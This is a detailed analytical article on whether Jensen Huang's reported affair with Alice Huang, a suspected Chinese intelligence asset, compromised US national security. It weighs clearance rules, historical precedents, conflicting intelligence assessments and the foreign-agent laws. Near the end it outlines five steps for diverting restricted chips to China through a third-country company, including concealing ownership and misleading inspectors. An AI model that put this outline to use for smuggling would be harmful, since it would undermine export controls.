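The US government has detailed rules about risky relationships for deciding whom to trust with secrets. They are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent and which took effect in June 2017. The guidelines apply to people who need access to classified information or hold a "sensitive position", including contractors and consultants. They don't apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress, and they would apply to Jensen Huang only if he held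 a clearance or such a position.

A sensitive position is one whose holder could seriously harm national security even without access to anything classified. The definition covers only jobs in or supporting a government agency, but the same reasoning would apply to the head of a company whose products the government restricts for security reasons.

An official called an adjudicator weighs a person's whole record under 13 guidelines, three of which bear on an affair with a suspected agent. A relationship with a foreign citizen is a concern under Guideline B, on foreign influence, if it creates a heightened risk of manipulation or pressure. So is an unauthorized association with a "suspected or known agent" of a foreign intelligence service. Reporting the contact promptly counts in the person's favor. The guideline does not list ignorance of the other person's work as a mitigating condition,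 but adjudicators consider "knowledgeable participation" when they weigh any conduct.

An affair does not in itself disqualify anyone under Guideline D, on sexual behavior. It becomes a concern if it involves a crime, shows a lack of judgment or discretion, or leaves the person open to coercion. Conduct that is "strictly private, consensual, and discreet" may be excusable. That test is awkward to apply to an extramarital affair, because keeping the affair secret also gives a blackmailer more leverage.

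Guideline E, on personal conduct, directly covers this problem of concealment that gives a foreign intelligence service leverage over someone, including hiding anything that could damage the person's standing if it became known. Lying to security investigators is a separate and serious concern. Disclosure helps with both, since nobody can threaten to reveal an affair that the spouse and the employer already know about, but it doesn't undo anything the person did under pressure beforehand.

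Adjudicators must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security". They can therefore withdraw a clearance without concluding that anything leaked, and often without deciding whether the other person was a spy. A respondent who applied the same standard to Jensen Huang could easily answer "yes". But an adjudicator decides whether to trust someone in the future, while the pollster asked whether something had already happened.

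### Profumo, Petraeus and Swalwell

John Profumo was Britain's Secretary of State for War when he had an affair with Christine Keeler in 1961. She was also having an affair with Yevgeny Ivanov, an attaché at the Soviet embassy, according to The Independent. Profumo denied his affair in Parliament, then admitted he had lied, and resigned in June 1963. The government asked a senior judge, Lord Denning, to investigate. According to The National Archives' *Lord Denning's Report on the Inquiry into the Security Aspects*, his task included considering whether national security had been, or might have been, endangered.

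Denning found no breach of security. A BBC summary reprinted by the Macau Daily Times used the same word as YouGov, reporting his conclusion that national security had not been "compromised". But he also wrote that Profumo had shown "a character defect which pointed to his being a security risk", and that Keeler might have tried to blackmail him for secrets, according to Time's *Great Britain*. By Denning's account, national security was arguably compromised if the word means put at risk, but not if it means exposed.

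British politicians argued over this difference. In the Commons debate on the report (Hansard, 1963), the opposition leader, Harold Wilson, accepted that there was no reason to think anything had leaked, but added that "this could never be proved" because the security services had not known what was going on when the danger was greatest. He complained that "a grave risk continued and was not dealt with". The Spectator (1963) dismissed the security aspect as "purely notional", arguing that any risk had been handled and that the association had ended long before the scandal broke.

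Keeler claimed that a mutual friend, Stephen Ward, had told her to ask Profumo about military secrets. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, thought her claims had "no security significance", according to files that Declassified UK describes.

Denning also raised the possibility of damage without a leak. He suggested that Ivanov may have had orders to set off a scandal to weaken American trust in the British government, and that if so "he succeeded only too well". A respondent who thought the US was worse off because Nvidia had lost its chief executive would be making a similar claim.

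David Petraeus exposed classified information. While commanding the international force in Afghanistan, he kept notebooks that contained the identities of covert officers, war strategy and accounts of his discussions with the president, according to court documents quoted in Just Security's *Lessons from Petraeus's Guilty Plea for Trump's Classified Docs Investigation*. In August 2011, shortly before he became director of the CIA, he left the notebooks for several days at the Washington home of Paula Broadwell, his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. He had already told her they were "highly classified". In 2012 he told FBI agents that he had never given her classified information.

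The Justice Department charged him with one count of unauthorized removal and retention of classified material, and he pleaded guilty in 2015. He was convicted only of taking and keeping the notebooks, although he also admitted sharing them. The judge sentenced him to two years of probation and raised the agreed fine from $40,000 to $100,000.

None of the classified information appeared in the biography, according to court documents cited in Military Times' *Petraeus to plead guilty to mishandling classified information* (2015). The Washington Times (2015) reported that officials, including President Obama, did not believe the disclosures had put the country in danger. The disclosures were still a compromise under the National Security Agency's definition, because Broadwell was not authorized to see the notebooks' contents. Someone who takes "compromise" to mean harm to the country could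 conclude from the same facts that there was none.

The case of Eric Swalwell, then a Democratic congressman from California, resembles the present one more closely because it involves a suspected Chinese agent. Axios' *Suspected Chinese spy targeted California politicians* reported in 2020 that US officials believed a Chinese woman named Christine Fang had worked for the Ministry of State Security. She had helped raise money for Swalwell's 2014 campaign and place an intern in his office. Federal investigators warned Swalwell about her around 2015, and an intelligence official told Axios that Swalwell immediately cut off contact. If Jensen Huang's defense is true, he never received such a warning.

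ABC7's *FBI files reveal former Rep. Eric Swalwell admitted relationship* (2026) describes records that the White House released this August. In them, Swalwell admits to a few physical encounters with Fang but denies that the two were ever a couple. The FBI had investigated whether his office promised internships in exchange for donations, but found no evidence that it had and no violations of federal corruption laws by Swalwell.

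The House Ethics Committee closed its own inquiry without a finding against him. Its chairman and senior Democrat wrote to him that the committee would take "no further action", and gave him a general caution that foreign governments may seek improper influence through gifts and other interactions (Guest and Wild, 2023).

These inquiries were about corruption and House rules, so clearing Swalwell of wrongdoing did not settle whether China had gained anything. Officials told Axios that they did not believe Fang had received or passed on classified information, but one of them called the case "a big deal". Axios explains that an official's habits, schedule, friendships and even rumors about the official are useful to a foreign intelligence agency. China could therefore have learned something useful even if no secrets leaked.

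No court has convicted Fang of anything. The FBI believed she might have broken campaign finance laws, but according to ABC7, prosecutors decided a case was not viable because of national security concerns. Prosecutors may avoid a trial that might reveal secrets, so the lack of a trial is weak evidence that a suspected agent did nothing wrong.

### A spy who learns nothing and a leak to a dentist

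Real cases mix the meanings together, so it helps to imagine simpler ones.

Suppose a foreign agent spends a year in a relationship with a weapons engineer. He is single and has nothing to hide, never talks about work, and keeps no papers at home. Her superiors give up and recall her. The relationship has exposed no information, influenced no policy and given nobody leverage. But for a year, a hostile government had someone close to a man who knew secrets, and only his discretion protected them. Anyone who thinks this compromised security must be using "compromised" to mean "put at risk".

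If the engineer is married, the agent has leverage over him from the first night, even if she never uses it. After a year, she would almost certainly also know at least when he travels and which colleagues he dislikes.

Suppose an official takes a classified plan home and leaves it on the kitchen table. Her husband reads two pages and never mentions it to anyone. Under the strictest official definition, this is a compromise, because an unauthorized person has seen classified information. But no foreign government is involved, and the country is as safe as before. Most people would probably say that the official had broken the rules, but would find it odd to say that she had compromised national security.

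In everyday use, "compromised" seems to require some connection to an adversary, which the official definition leaves out. That may be why the suspicion about Alice Huang matters so much. If Jensen Huang's affair had been with someone who had no suspected ties to an adversary, a pollster probably wouldn't have asked about national security.

### The argument behind a "yes"

The fullest case for answering "yes" has four premises:

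1. Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence.
2. The relationship gave her access to something that matters to US security.
3. Information, influence or goods reached China through it.
4. The United States is less secure as a result.

Unnamed US officials assert the first premise, and the Chinese government denies it. The other premises need separate evidence, because a spy may not succeed. How many of the premises a respondent needs depends on what they mean by "compromised".

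| Meaning of "compromised" | 1. She worked for Chinese intelligence | 2. She had access | 3. Something reached China | 4. The US is less secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information exposed | No | Yes | No, reaching her is enough | No |
| Sensitive unclassified information exposed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person open to Chinese pressure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Government policy influenced by China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
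| A risk created | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Real harm done by Chinese spying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. The case of unclassified information needs the last two premises because companies often lose trade secrets, and such a loss concerns only Nvidia's shareholders unless it helps a rival state. It doesn't need the first premise, because a businesswoman with no link to any intelligence service could also pass a chip design to China. The case of policy influence doesn't need the fourth premise if a government loses something whenever a foreign power secretly steers its decisions, even toward a harmless result. That assumption seems reasonable.

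The risk meaning requires only the first two premises, and the clearance rules require even less, because a suspected agent is enough. That lower standard suits decisions about whom to trust in the future but works less well for judging past events. If it turned out that Alice Huang had never worked for China, most people would conclude it had been a false alarm.

The second premise needs scrutiny, because someone can be close to an important man without having access to what he knows. Nvidia said that customers such as Megaspeed receive no information relevant to national security. But that statement doesn't cover what two people might say to each other in private, including about President Trump's thinking on chip sales.

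The public argument has been most confused about the third premise. When Nvidia's directors wrote that they had no reason to believe national security had been compromised, they mentioned it alongside the company's secrets, so they probably meant that nothing had leaked. A respondent who answered "yes" because they thought the relationship was dangerous would not be contradicting the directors.

The fourth premise depends on what would have happened otherwise. Jensen Huang had strong commercial reasons to want chip sales to China, and if he would have lobbied for them just as hard without ever meeting Alice Huang, any encouragement from her changed nothing. Passing on information can also make no difference if it is out of date or already known in Beijing. There may even have been some benefit to US security, because American officials had her under surveillance and could have learned about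 Chinese intelligence by watching her.

Each added premise makes a "yes" harder to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent thinks the first premise is 80% likely, and that each later one is 80% likely if those before it are true. The chance that the first two are true, which is enough for security to have been at risk, is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance that all four are true, which real harm requires, is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This respondent should answer "yes" if the question is about risk and "no" if it is about real harm. To think real harm more likely than not, they would need to give each premise a probability of at least about 84%, compared with about 71% for risk.

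## The evidence that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence

American officials who know the intelligence on Alice Huang mostly agree that she was in touch with China's Ministry of State Security, but they disagree about whether she worked for it. *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a November 26 Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says that the FBI, the CIA and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, accept the same facts but interpret them differently.

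### Officers, agents, assets and contacts

Newspapers have called Alice Huang a spy, an asset and an operative, and much of the disagreement is about which word fits. An intelligence officer is an employee of a spy service. An agent, as spies use the word, is an outsider whom an officer has recruited and who knowingly works under that officer's direction. Many people use "asset" to mean an agent, but it can cover anyone a service is able to use, including someone who doesn't know who is using them. A contact is a person an officer talks to, and many business people have been contacts of a spy service without doing anything for it.

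In *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told Tatlow he thought it least likely that Alice Huang was an officer the ministry had placed at Megaspeed. She might instead have been a willing recruit whom the ministry pointed toward Jensen Huang, or who spotted the opportunity herself. Tatlow also lists a third kind of asset, a person the ministry draws in after a relationship has begun.

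Some of the ministry's officers do work under cover. Tatlow recounts the case of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director who posed as a representative of Chinese universities and invited American aviation engineers to give talks in China. While the engineers were at dinner, Xu's colleagues copied data from the computers in their hotel rooms. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. The US government has published nothing similar about Alice Huang.

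The idea that the ministry approached her late gained support on November 25, when CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reported that US officials had told congressional staff that the ministry may have been watching her, and that it sought information from her after the affair began. In that version, Chinese intelligence took an interest in her after she began an affair that nobody had sent her to start. The United States could lose just as much either way, but whether she "worked for" Chinese intelligence would then depend on how she responded.

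### What the Times' sources described

The first New York Times report gave a different order of events. According to its opening, which Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduces, American officials investigated Alice Huang over suspected chip diversion and concluded that she was an asset "funneling information to Beijing". The surveillance turned up Jensen Huang only after that. If that is right, officials reached their conclusion about her before they knew of the relationship, and the ministry did not need the affair to become interested in her.

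The second report, on November 6, drew on a classified memo that Rubio had written earlier in the year. The opening that Slashdot excerpted called her "a spy" for the ministry. Reuters later summarized the same Times report more cautiously, saying the memo indicated that the ministry had recruited her, "potentially as an asset". Most headlines dropped the important qualifier "potentially". The memo remains secret, so readers can't check which summary is more accurate.

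On November 22, The New York Times published the most detailed account so far, citing several people with knowledge of the intelligence reports. They said that Alice Huang had kept in touch with an officer of the ministry for more than a year, during at least part of her relationship with Jensen Huang. They also said that her business partner Kang Wei, whom people often introduced as her husband, had worked with the ministry. Neither she nor Kang responded to the newspaper's questions. An earlier Times report had described connections between her family and Chinese defense contractors.

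More than a year of contact with one intelligence officer is hard to explain as chance, and it suggests that the ministry thought she was worth the effort. It doesn't show what she told the officer or whether she felt free to end the contact. The same Times article also mentions shipping records, but those concern a network of companies under investigation for chip smuggling, and a person can help smuggle chips for money without meeting an intelligence officer.

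### Rubio's memo and the CIA report behind it

On the poll's first day, the Washington Post reported that Rubio had based his memo on a CIA report and had made it sound more certain. *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang's Affair* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the Post's source as saying that Rubio was "recasting the agency's reporting in his own more assertive terms". Hindustan Times summarized the story the same way in *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026).

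Anzalone's headline goes further than the quotation. According to the Post, Rubio wrote a new document and did not change the CIA's report. Officials at his level often summarize intelligence for the president, and they are entitled to draw bolder conclusions than the analysts did. The memo did damage when it leaked, because many readers mistook one official's interpretation for the settled view of the spy agencies.

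The Post's claim rested on a single unnamed source. The journalist Ken Klippenstein later published a stronger version, which Raw Story's *Insiders say Rubio 'cooked the books' on spy story* (2026) relays. His anonymous sources denied that US intelligence had ever concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, and accused Rubio of distorting the intelligence to hurt rivals in the cabinet. People in a cabinet feud have obvious reasons to accuse each other. Rubio had a motive too, since he has long favored a harder line on China and the Post described Jensen Huang's departure as "a huge victory" for officials who want one.

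Other doubts had surfaced in the days before the poll. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was unsure whether Alice Huang was a spy even after a classified briefing, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Top Intel Dem Unsure if Alice Huang Is a Chinese Spy* (2026). CNN's sources said the agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with the Chinese government, according to a report from the Dutch wire service ANP in Nieuws.nl's *CNN* (2026). Trump told reporters that nobody had determined whether she was a spy, according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang may not be a China spy* (2026).

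So a very attentive respondent could have known by November 13 that the first premise was in dispute.

### How the agencies read the same intelligence

By late November, the FBI's view was that the intelligence did not show Alice Huang to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne. This is the most direct challenge to the first premise, and it comes from the agency responsible for catching foreign spies in the United States. However, it does not rule out the possibility that she worked for Chinese intelligence.

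Two people briefed on the intelligence told Reuters that the CIA did not think the reporting clearly showed that she had sensitive national security information or was passing it to China, though the agency left open that new evidence might emerge. That assessment is mostly about what she knew and what reached China, not whether she worked for Chinese intelligence. The CIA's analysis was that she was in touch with the ministry because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence authorities. Some other officials took the contact itself as a sign that she was cooperating with Beijing.

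This is hard to reconcile with the first Times report, which described her as "funneling information". The two accounts conflict less if the information was gossip about a powerful man's plans and moods, which a spy service would welcome but the CIA might not consider sensitive.

Reuters also found that the officials never formally debated their differing readings before Jensen Huang lost his job. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, held no cabinet-level meeting on the subject. At such a meeting, the CIA could have challenged any phrase in Rubio's memo that went beyond the CIA's own report.

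American intelligence analysts use standard terms to express this sort of uncertainty. "Likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts separately state their confidence in a judgment, based on the evidence behind it. High confidence generally means they have good information from several sources, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough, and low confidence means it is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful origin. An analyst can therefore call something likely with low confidence if that is the best guess from poor evidence.

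Such judgments can differ widely between agencies, as they did on the origin of Covid-19. The FBI favored a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA adopted the same view with low confidence. Several other agencies thought, with low confidence, that the virus had probably spread naturally from animals.

No agency has published an estimate of how likely it is that Alice Huang was an asset, or how confident it is in that judgment. If a newspaper reports that officials "concluded" she was one, they may have been nearly certain or thought it only slightly more likely than not.

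Her contact with the ministry is the best-supported part of the case. Sources described it to both the Times and Reuters, but the two reports are less independent than they seem because the sources were describing the same classified reports. By Reuters' account, the officials who doubt that she was a spy accept the underlying facts. Her willing recruitment is much less certain. In the earlier example, a "yes" about risk required a probability of about 71% for each of the first two premises. Someone could reasonably assign that probability to the first premise if it covers a citizen who answers the ministry's questions because she dares not refuse, but would have trouble justifying it if the premise requires a willing recruit, since the FBI thinks the evidence doesn't show one.

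### What officials have said under their own names

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who declined to be named. Public statements are vaguer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was unclear whether Alice Huang was an asset of Chinese intelligence.

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, first spoke publicly about the case on December 5, at a defense conference in California. According to *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), he described how several agencies had tracked her. When the moderator asked about her links to the ministry, he answered that all Chinese nationals are "required to share information with Chinese intelligence services".

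The Times reported that the CIA director had "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, rejected that reading in *No, New York Times* (2026). He pointed out that if the remark confirmed anything about her, it confirmed the same thing about every Chinese citizen. His logic is sound, because a fact that is equally true of spies and everyone else can't help to tell them apart.

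Clarke also explains that China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to assist in intelligence work and allows the intelligence authorities to demand their help. The law sets no penalty for declining, but it allows up to 15 days of detention for "preventing" intelligence work, which may or may not cover a refusal. He thinks the lack of a clear penalty makes little practical difference, because the Chinese state can threaten people without any legal basis and they know it. But he calls the idea that every citizen is cooperating "preposterous". The law makes it easy to believe that the ministry could have pressured Alice Huang, but does not show whether it did.

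*Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin* (Geraghty, 2026) drew a stronger conclusion from the same appearance. Ratcliffe had said that he briefed the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders and senior intelligence committee members who hear the most sensitive secrets. Geraghty argued that Ratcliffe would have had little reason to do so if Alice Huang's actions had never endangered national security. The briefing does suggest that the CIA took the matter seriously, but directors also brief Congress on suspicions and on scandals already in the news. Himes, a member of the Gang of Eight, had been left unsure by his own classified briefing in November.

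Geraghty also argues that formal training and membership don't matter, because anyone "reporting back to the Chinese government" is "a de facto spy" (quoted in Davis, 2026, *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal*). That is a sensible definition, but the agencies disagree about whether Alice Huang was reporting back.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more specific. Stanciuc reports that he spoke of "ongoing FBI investigations" involving Alice Huang and said US agencies had picked up communications involving her under Section 702, which lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Stanciuc's account of his remarks describes the surveillance but doesn't give the contents of the messages.

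### The foreign-agent investigation

On December 6, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported a Justice Department investigation separate from the existing one into export controls. The FBI is examining whether Alice Huang broke the Foreign Agents Registration Act or Section 951, a criminal statute. As of December 7, prosecutors had not charged her with a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said prosecutors have no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026).

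The word "agent" has a different meaning here. In the registration act, it covers lobbyists and publicists who work openly for foreign clients and only have to declare it. The main difference from the espionage statutes is that neither law requires prosecutors to show that anyone passed on a secret.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove, in outline | Secret information needed? | Maximum prison term |
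|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | The person did political, publicity, fundraising or lobbying work in the US for a foreign government, company or other foreign principal, and willfully failed to register | No | 5 years |
| Section 951 | The person acted in the US under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general | No | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The person stole or passed on a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | Yes, a trade secret | 15 years |
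| Espionage for a foreign government | The person passed on defense information, or tried to, with intent or reason to believe that it would harm the US or help a foreign nation | Yes, defense information | Life, or death in some cases |

A conviction under Section 951 would come close to proving the first premise if the government was China's and its spies gave the direction. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that merely pursuing the same goals as a foreign government does not make someone its agent under this law. A conviction under the registration act could prove much less, because the foreign principal might be an ordinary Chinese company that wanted a change in American policy.

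Both laws also apply to conduct inside the United States, and both make exceptions for ordinary business. Alice Huang ran a company in Singapore, so prosecutors would have to prove that she did something in the United States beyond buying chips.

The FBI can open an investigation on far weaker evidence than a charge requires. This helps explain how it could doubt in November that the intelligence showed Alice Huang to be an asset and still be investigating her in December. Investigators can look for evidence that an intercepted message doesn't provide, such as bank records and witnesses. As in Christine Fang's case, the lack of charges is only weak evidence in Alice Huang's favor, and she may also be beyond the reach of American courts.

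### The denials

China's foreign ministry has again denied the claim that she acted as a foreign agent, calling it "baseless". The ministry would almost certainly say this whether or not the claim were true, so its denial is weak evidence.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left the company on August 30, 2025. If that date is right, she had already left for most of the period in which she was allegedly in touch with the ministry's officer.

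Alice Huang is not known to have responded publicly. *Newsweek* tried to reach her on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and through Megaspeed, without success, and Reuters could not reach her either. Tatlow wrote on November 11 that Alice Huang's whereabouts were unknown. Her silence is not evidence of guilt, because any competent lawyer would advise a person in her position to say nothing.

Jensen Huang says he did not know Alice Huang was a suspected intelligence operative until he read it in the Times, according to *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). Despite its headline, the article describes an investigation of Alice Huang. The Times' reporting partly supports him, since it found that officials never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning the government sometimes gives people it believes a foreign service is targeting. Tangermann adds that further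 hearings will examine whether he lied under oath about how much he knew.

His ignorance, if genuine, has no bearing on whether she worked for the ministry, because a good spy's target is not supposed to know. It also would not fully excuse him. Tangermann describes him as holding a high-level government security clearance, so the clearance rules on foreign relationships would have applied to him. Ratcliffe said he should have disclosed the relationship.

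## The evidence that secrets, influence or chips reached China

For a link between Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence to have harmed the United States, she would have needed access to something valuable, and it would have had to reach China and make a difference there.

The affair gave Alice Huang an obvious opportunity to learn things from Jensen Huang, but nobody has publicly shown that she passed anything on. Even Jensen Huang now accepts that smugglers are getting Nvidia's chips into China, but there is little sign that the affair helped them.

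### A nuclear clearance

According to a CNN report cited in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, the Department of Energy granted Huang a Q clearance in 2019 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A Q clearance is one of the highest the government grants and allows access to highly classified information about nuclear weapons. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and now relies on computer simulations, and Nvidia has worked with the government on supercomputers for about a decade.

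A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but they must also need each secret for their job. What Jensen Huang saw is unknown. A chip supplier might learn a lot about how a weapons laboratory runs its calculations but almost nothing about the weapons themselves.

Accounts differ on when Jensen Huang's clearance ended. According to Harrison Dupré, he held it until as recently as March 2026, when he joined the president's council of science advisers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it ended when Huang left Nvidia in November and that he was "quite unlikely" to get a new one, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) cites three sources for the November date. November is more likely, since Wright runs the department that reportedly granted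 the clearance. CNN may only have meant that Huang still had it in March. Either way, he had it throughout his sexual relationship with Alice Huang, which he said began in 2024 and continued through 2025.

Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he had not reported the relationship, in an exchange that Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026) quotes from the New York Times. He said his lawyers had advised him that he did not have to disclose her on the form. Holders must renew a Q clearance every five years, so he would have filled in a new form in about 2024. If he signed it before the relationship became close, it may have been accurate at the time. But Senator Catherine Cortez Masto had reminded him that holders must report "close and continuing contact" with foreigners, and a correct form would not excuse him from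 reporting a relationship that began later.

This is the best evidence in the case if "compromised" means open to pressure. A married man with a nuclear clearance was hiding a relationship from the government, and the woman who could expose him was a Chinese citizen in contact with the Ministry of State Security. It is much weaker evidence of a leak. According to Reuters, the CIA did not think the intelligence clearly showed that she had any sensitive national security information, let alone nuclear secrets.

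### His phone and computer in China

On December 1, Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees under oath and behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. That evening, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to this summary, Alice Huang at least once had "unmonitored access" in China to his devices, including a smartphone and a PC that held sensitive, unpublished information about Nvidia's business.

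Three days later, the same majority released the transcript with an index, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The index describes Huang as revealing that she "could have had access". The two descriptions could mean different things. A woman left alone in a hotel room with a locked, encrypted laptop could have had access to it, but she would probably have learned nothing. If she knew the passcode, she could have photographed messages or installed spyware in a few minutes. The committees' chairmen accuse Huang of "willful blindness" and have no reason to choose the milder reading, so the later wording is safer to rely on.

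He had also created part of this risk before she was involved. Anyone who takes a laptop full of company secrets to China risks having the files copied, and the Xu Yanjun case showed that Chinese intelligence officers can do this without the help of an affair. A companion with an innocent reason to be in the room would make it easier.

Jensen Huang told the House committees that he did not believe he had shared sensitive or confidential information with her. That wording does not rule out information he has forgotten sharing or did not consider sensitive. He described their communication as "sporadic", starting in late 2023 and ending a few months ago. He also said he routinely deletes his messages. Many executives do this, but it has removed evidence that might have cleared or implicated him.

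The committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes. Lawyers tell witnesses under oath not to guess, so a high count does not prove evasion. But some of the gaps are odd, such as when he could not recall whether he currently held a security clearance, which most people would remember.

The most useful information he could have given her may not have been secret. In 2025 he was pressing President Trump to allow more chip sales to China. If he had mentioned over dinner that the president was leaning toward approval, the remark would not have been classified, and he might not have thought of it as confidential. It would still have been useful to Chinese officials preparing for trade talks, and it would have left no trace on a laptop.

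### Nvidia's inquiry

Nvidia's directors had only just opened their inquiry on November 8 when they wrote that they had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. The Associated Press reported that the inquiry would examine all available information, a broad remit that gives little idea of what the inquiry would cover.

Outside lawyers working for a board can read the company's email, examine its laptops and question its employees. They might well discover that somebody copied files from Jensen Huang's computer, or that he told a sales manager to look after Megaspeed. But they cannot recover a private conversation or force Alice Huang to talk, and they can read intercepted messages only if the government shares them. So even after a thorough investigation, "no reason to believe" might be the most reassuring thing they could honestly write about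 private conversations.

The board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23, fifteen days after opening the inquiry, which is a short time to review several years of a chief executive's communications. Some senators want to question the directors. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of board members, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### Lobbying that began before the affair

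Jensen Huang publicly lobbied to sell Nvidia's chips to China, and the Trump administration formally approved H200 sales there in January 2026. Nvidia had a commercial interest in those sales, so his lobbying is not in itself evidence that China influenced him.

Nvidia wanted these sales anyway, which complicates the case for influence. Within about a month of the first controls in October 2022, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip modified to comply with the new rules. In May 2023, Jensen Huang publicly warned that the restrictions could do enormous damage to American technology companies. By his account, he did not meet Alice Huang until late that year, so he had already settled on his position, which was worth billions of dollars to Nvidia's shareholders.

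To show influence, someone would need evidence of a change, such as an argument Huang began making after she suggested it, or a request that served Beijing but not Nvidia. The H200 is a poor example because the Chinese government has restricted purchases of the chip since Trump approved it, which would be surprising if China had used an intelligence operation to get it. Beijing may have wanted the option to buy and then changed its mind, or its spies and industrial planners may have wanted different things.

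Trump had motives too. The deal gives the US government a 25% stake in certain sales to China, and Tangermann notes reports that Trump had demanded 50%. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suggested a more self-interested motive. In remarks transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), she pointed to $1 million Jensen Huang gave to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million he paid to dine with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, and $25 million Nvidia pledged toward the White House ballroom. She also accused Huang of lobbying to remove chip restrictions from last year's defense bill. This would be a serious complaint about money in politics, but it would explain the deal without any espionage.

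Trump may also have known about the suspicions. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports and official documents, dates his first briefing to October 2025, citing unnamed sources. If that is right, he approved the H200 about three months after hearing that its chief advocate was involved with a presumed spy, and any secret influence would probably have been less effective because he had reason to suspect it. Trump disputes part of this history. Asked whether Marco Rubio had told him about the relationship on the way to China in May 2026, he answered, "No, I didn't hear about it then."

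The lobbying and the approval are established, but no public evidence ties either to Alice Huang. She seems unlikely to have made a difference, because it is hard to name anything Jensen Huang would have done differently without her.

### Nvidia's contacts with investigators

A phone call by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, links the affair more directly to the government. In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees the chip controls, to ask whether Kessler's bureau had been involved when Singapore detained Alice Huang. By his own account, Jensen Huang was having an affair with her at the time. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting for the call.

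Teter could have had an ordinary reason to call, since Alice Huang ran a large customer that the government was investigating, and Nvidia needed to know how much trouble it was in. The call would look very different if Jensen Huang had asked for it. He testified that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but could not recall the details.

Public Trust Tracker describes another contact that August, which an unnamed Commerce official recounted to the Times. Teter told the investigators by email that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the matter "strictly by the book". Later in 2025, Commerce paused its work and the Justice Department took over the case.

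Warren cited reports that Commerce had "muzzled" its investigators. The pause is weak evidence of that, because the Justice Department had reportedly asked for the transfer, and regulators often stand aside when prosecutors open a criminal case. If Nvidia was trying to stop the investigation, it failed, because the investigation continued as a criminal one.

### How chips reach China through a third country

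In his testimony, Jensen Huang described a supply chain with many hands in it. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers, and the makers sell the servers to data centers. Somebody who wanted to divert chips through such a chain could proceed as follows:

1. The organizers set up or take over a data-center company in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia, where buyers have generally not needed a US license. They hide any Chinese owner, because since October 2023 the controls have also covered companies abroad whose parent is based in China.
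2. The company orders servers from a computer maker. Nvidia may never deal with the company directly.
3. The servers arrive in Malaysia with accurate paperwork. If the company really has no Chinese parent, everyone may have obeyed the law so far.
4. The company moves some of the servers to a warehouse, describes them as something else, and sends them to China, perhaps through another trader. This is the crime.
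5. When inspectors come, the company says that the missing servers are at another site, or shows them the same servers twice.

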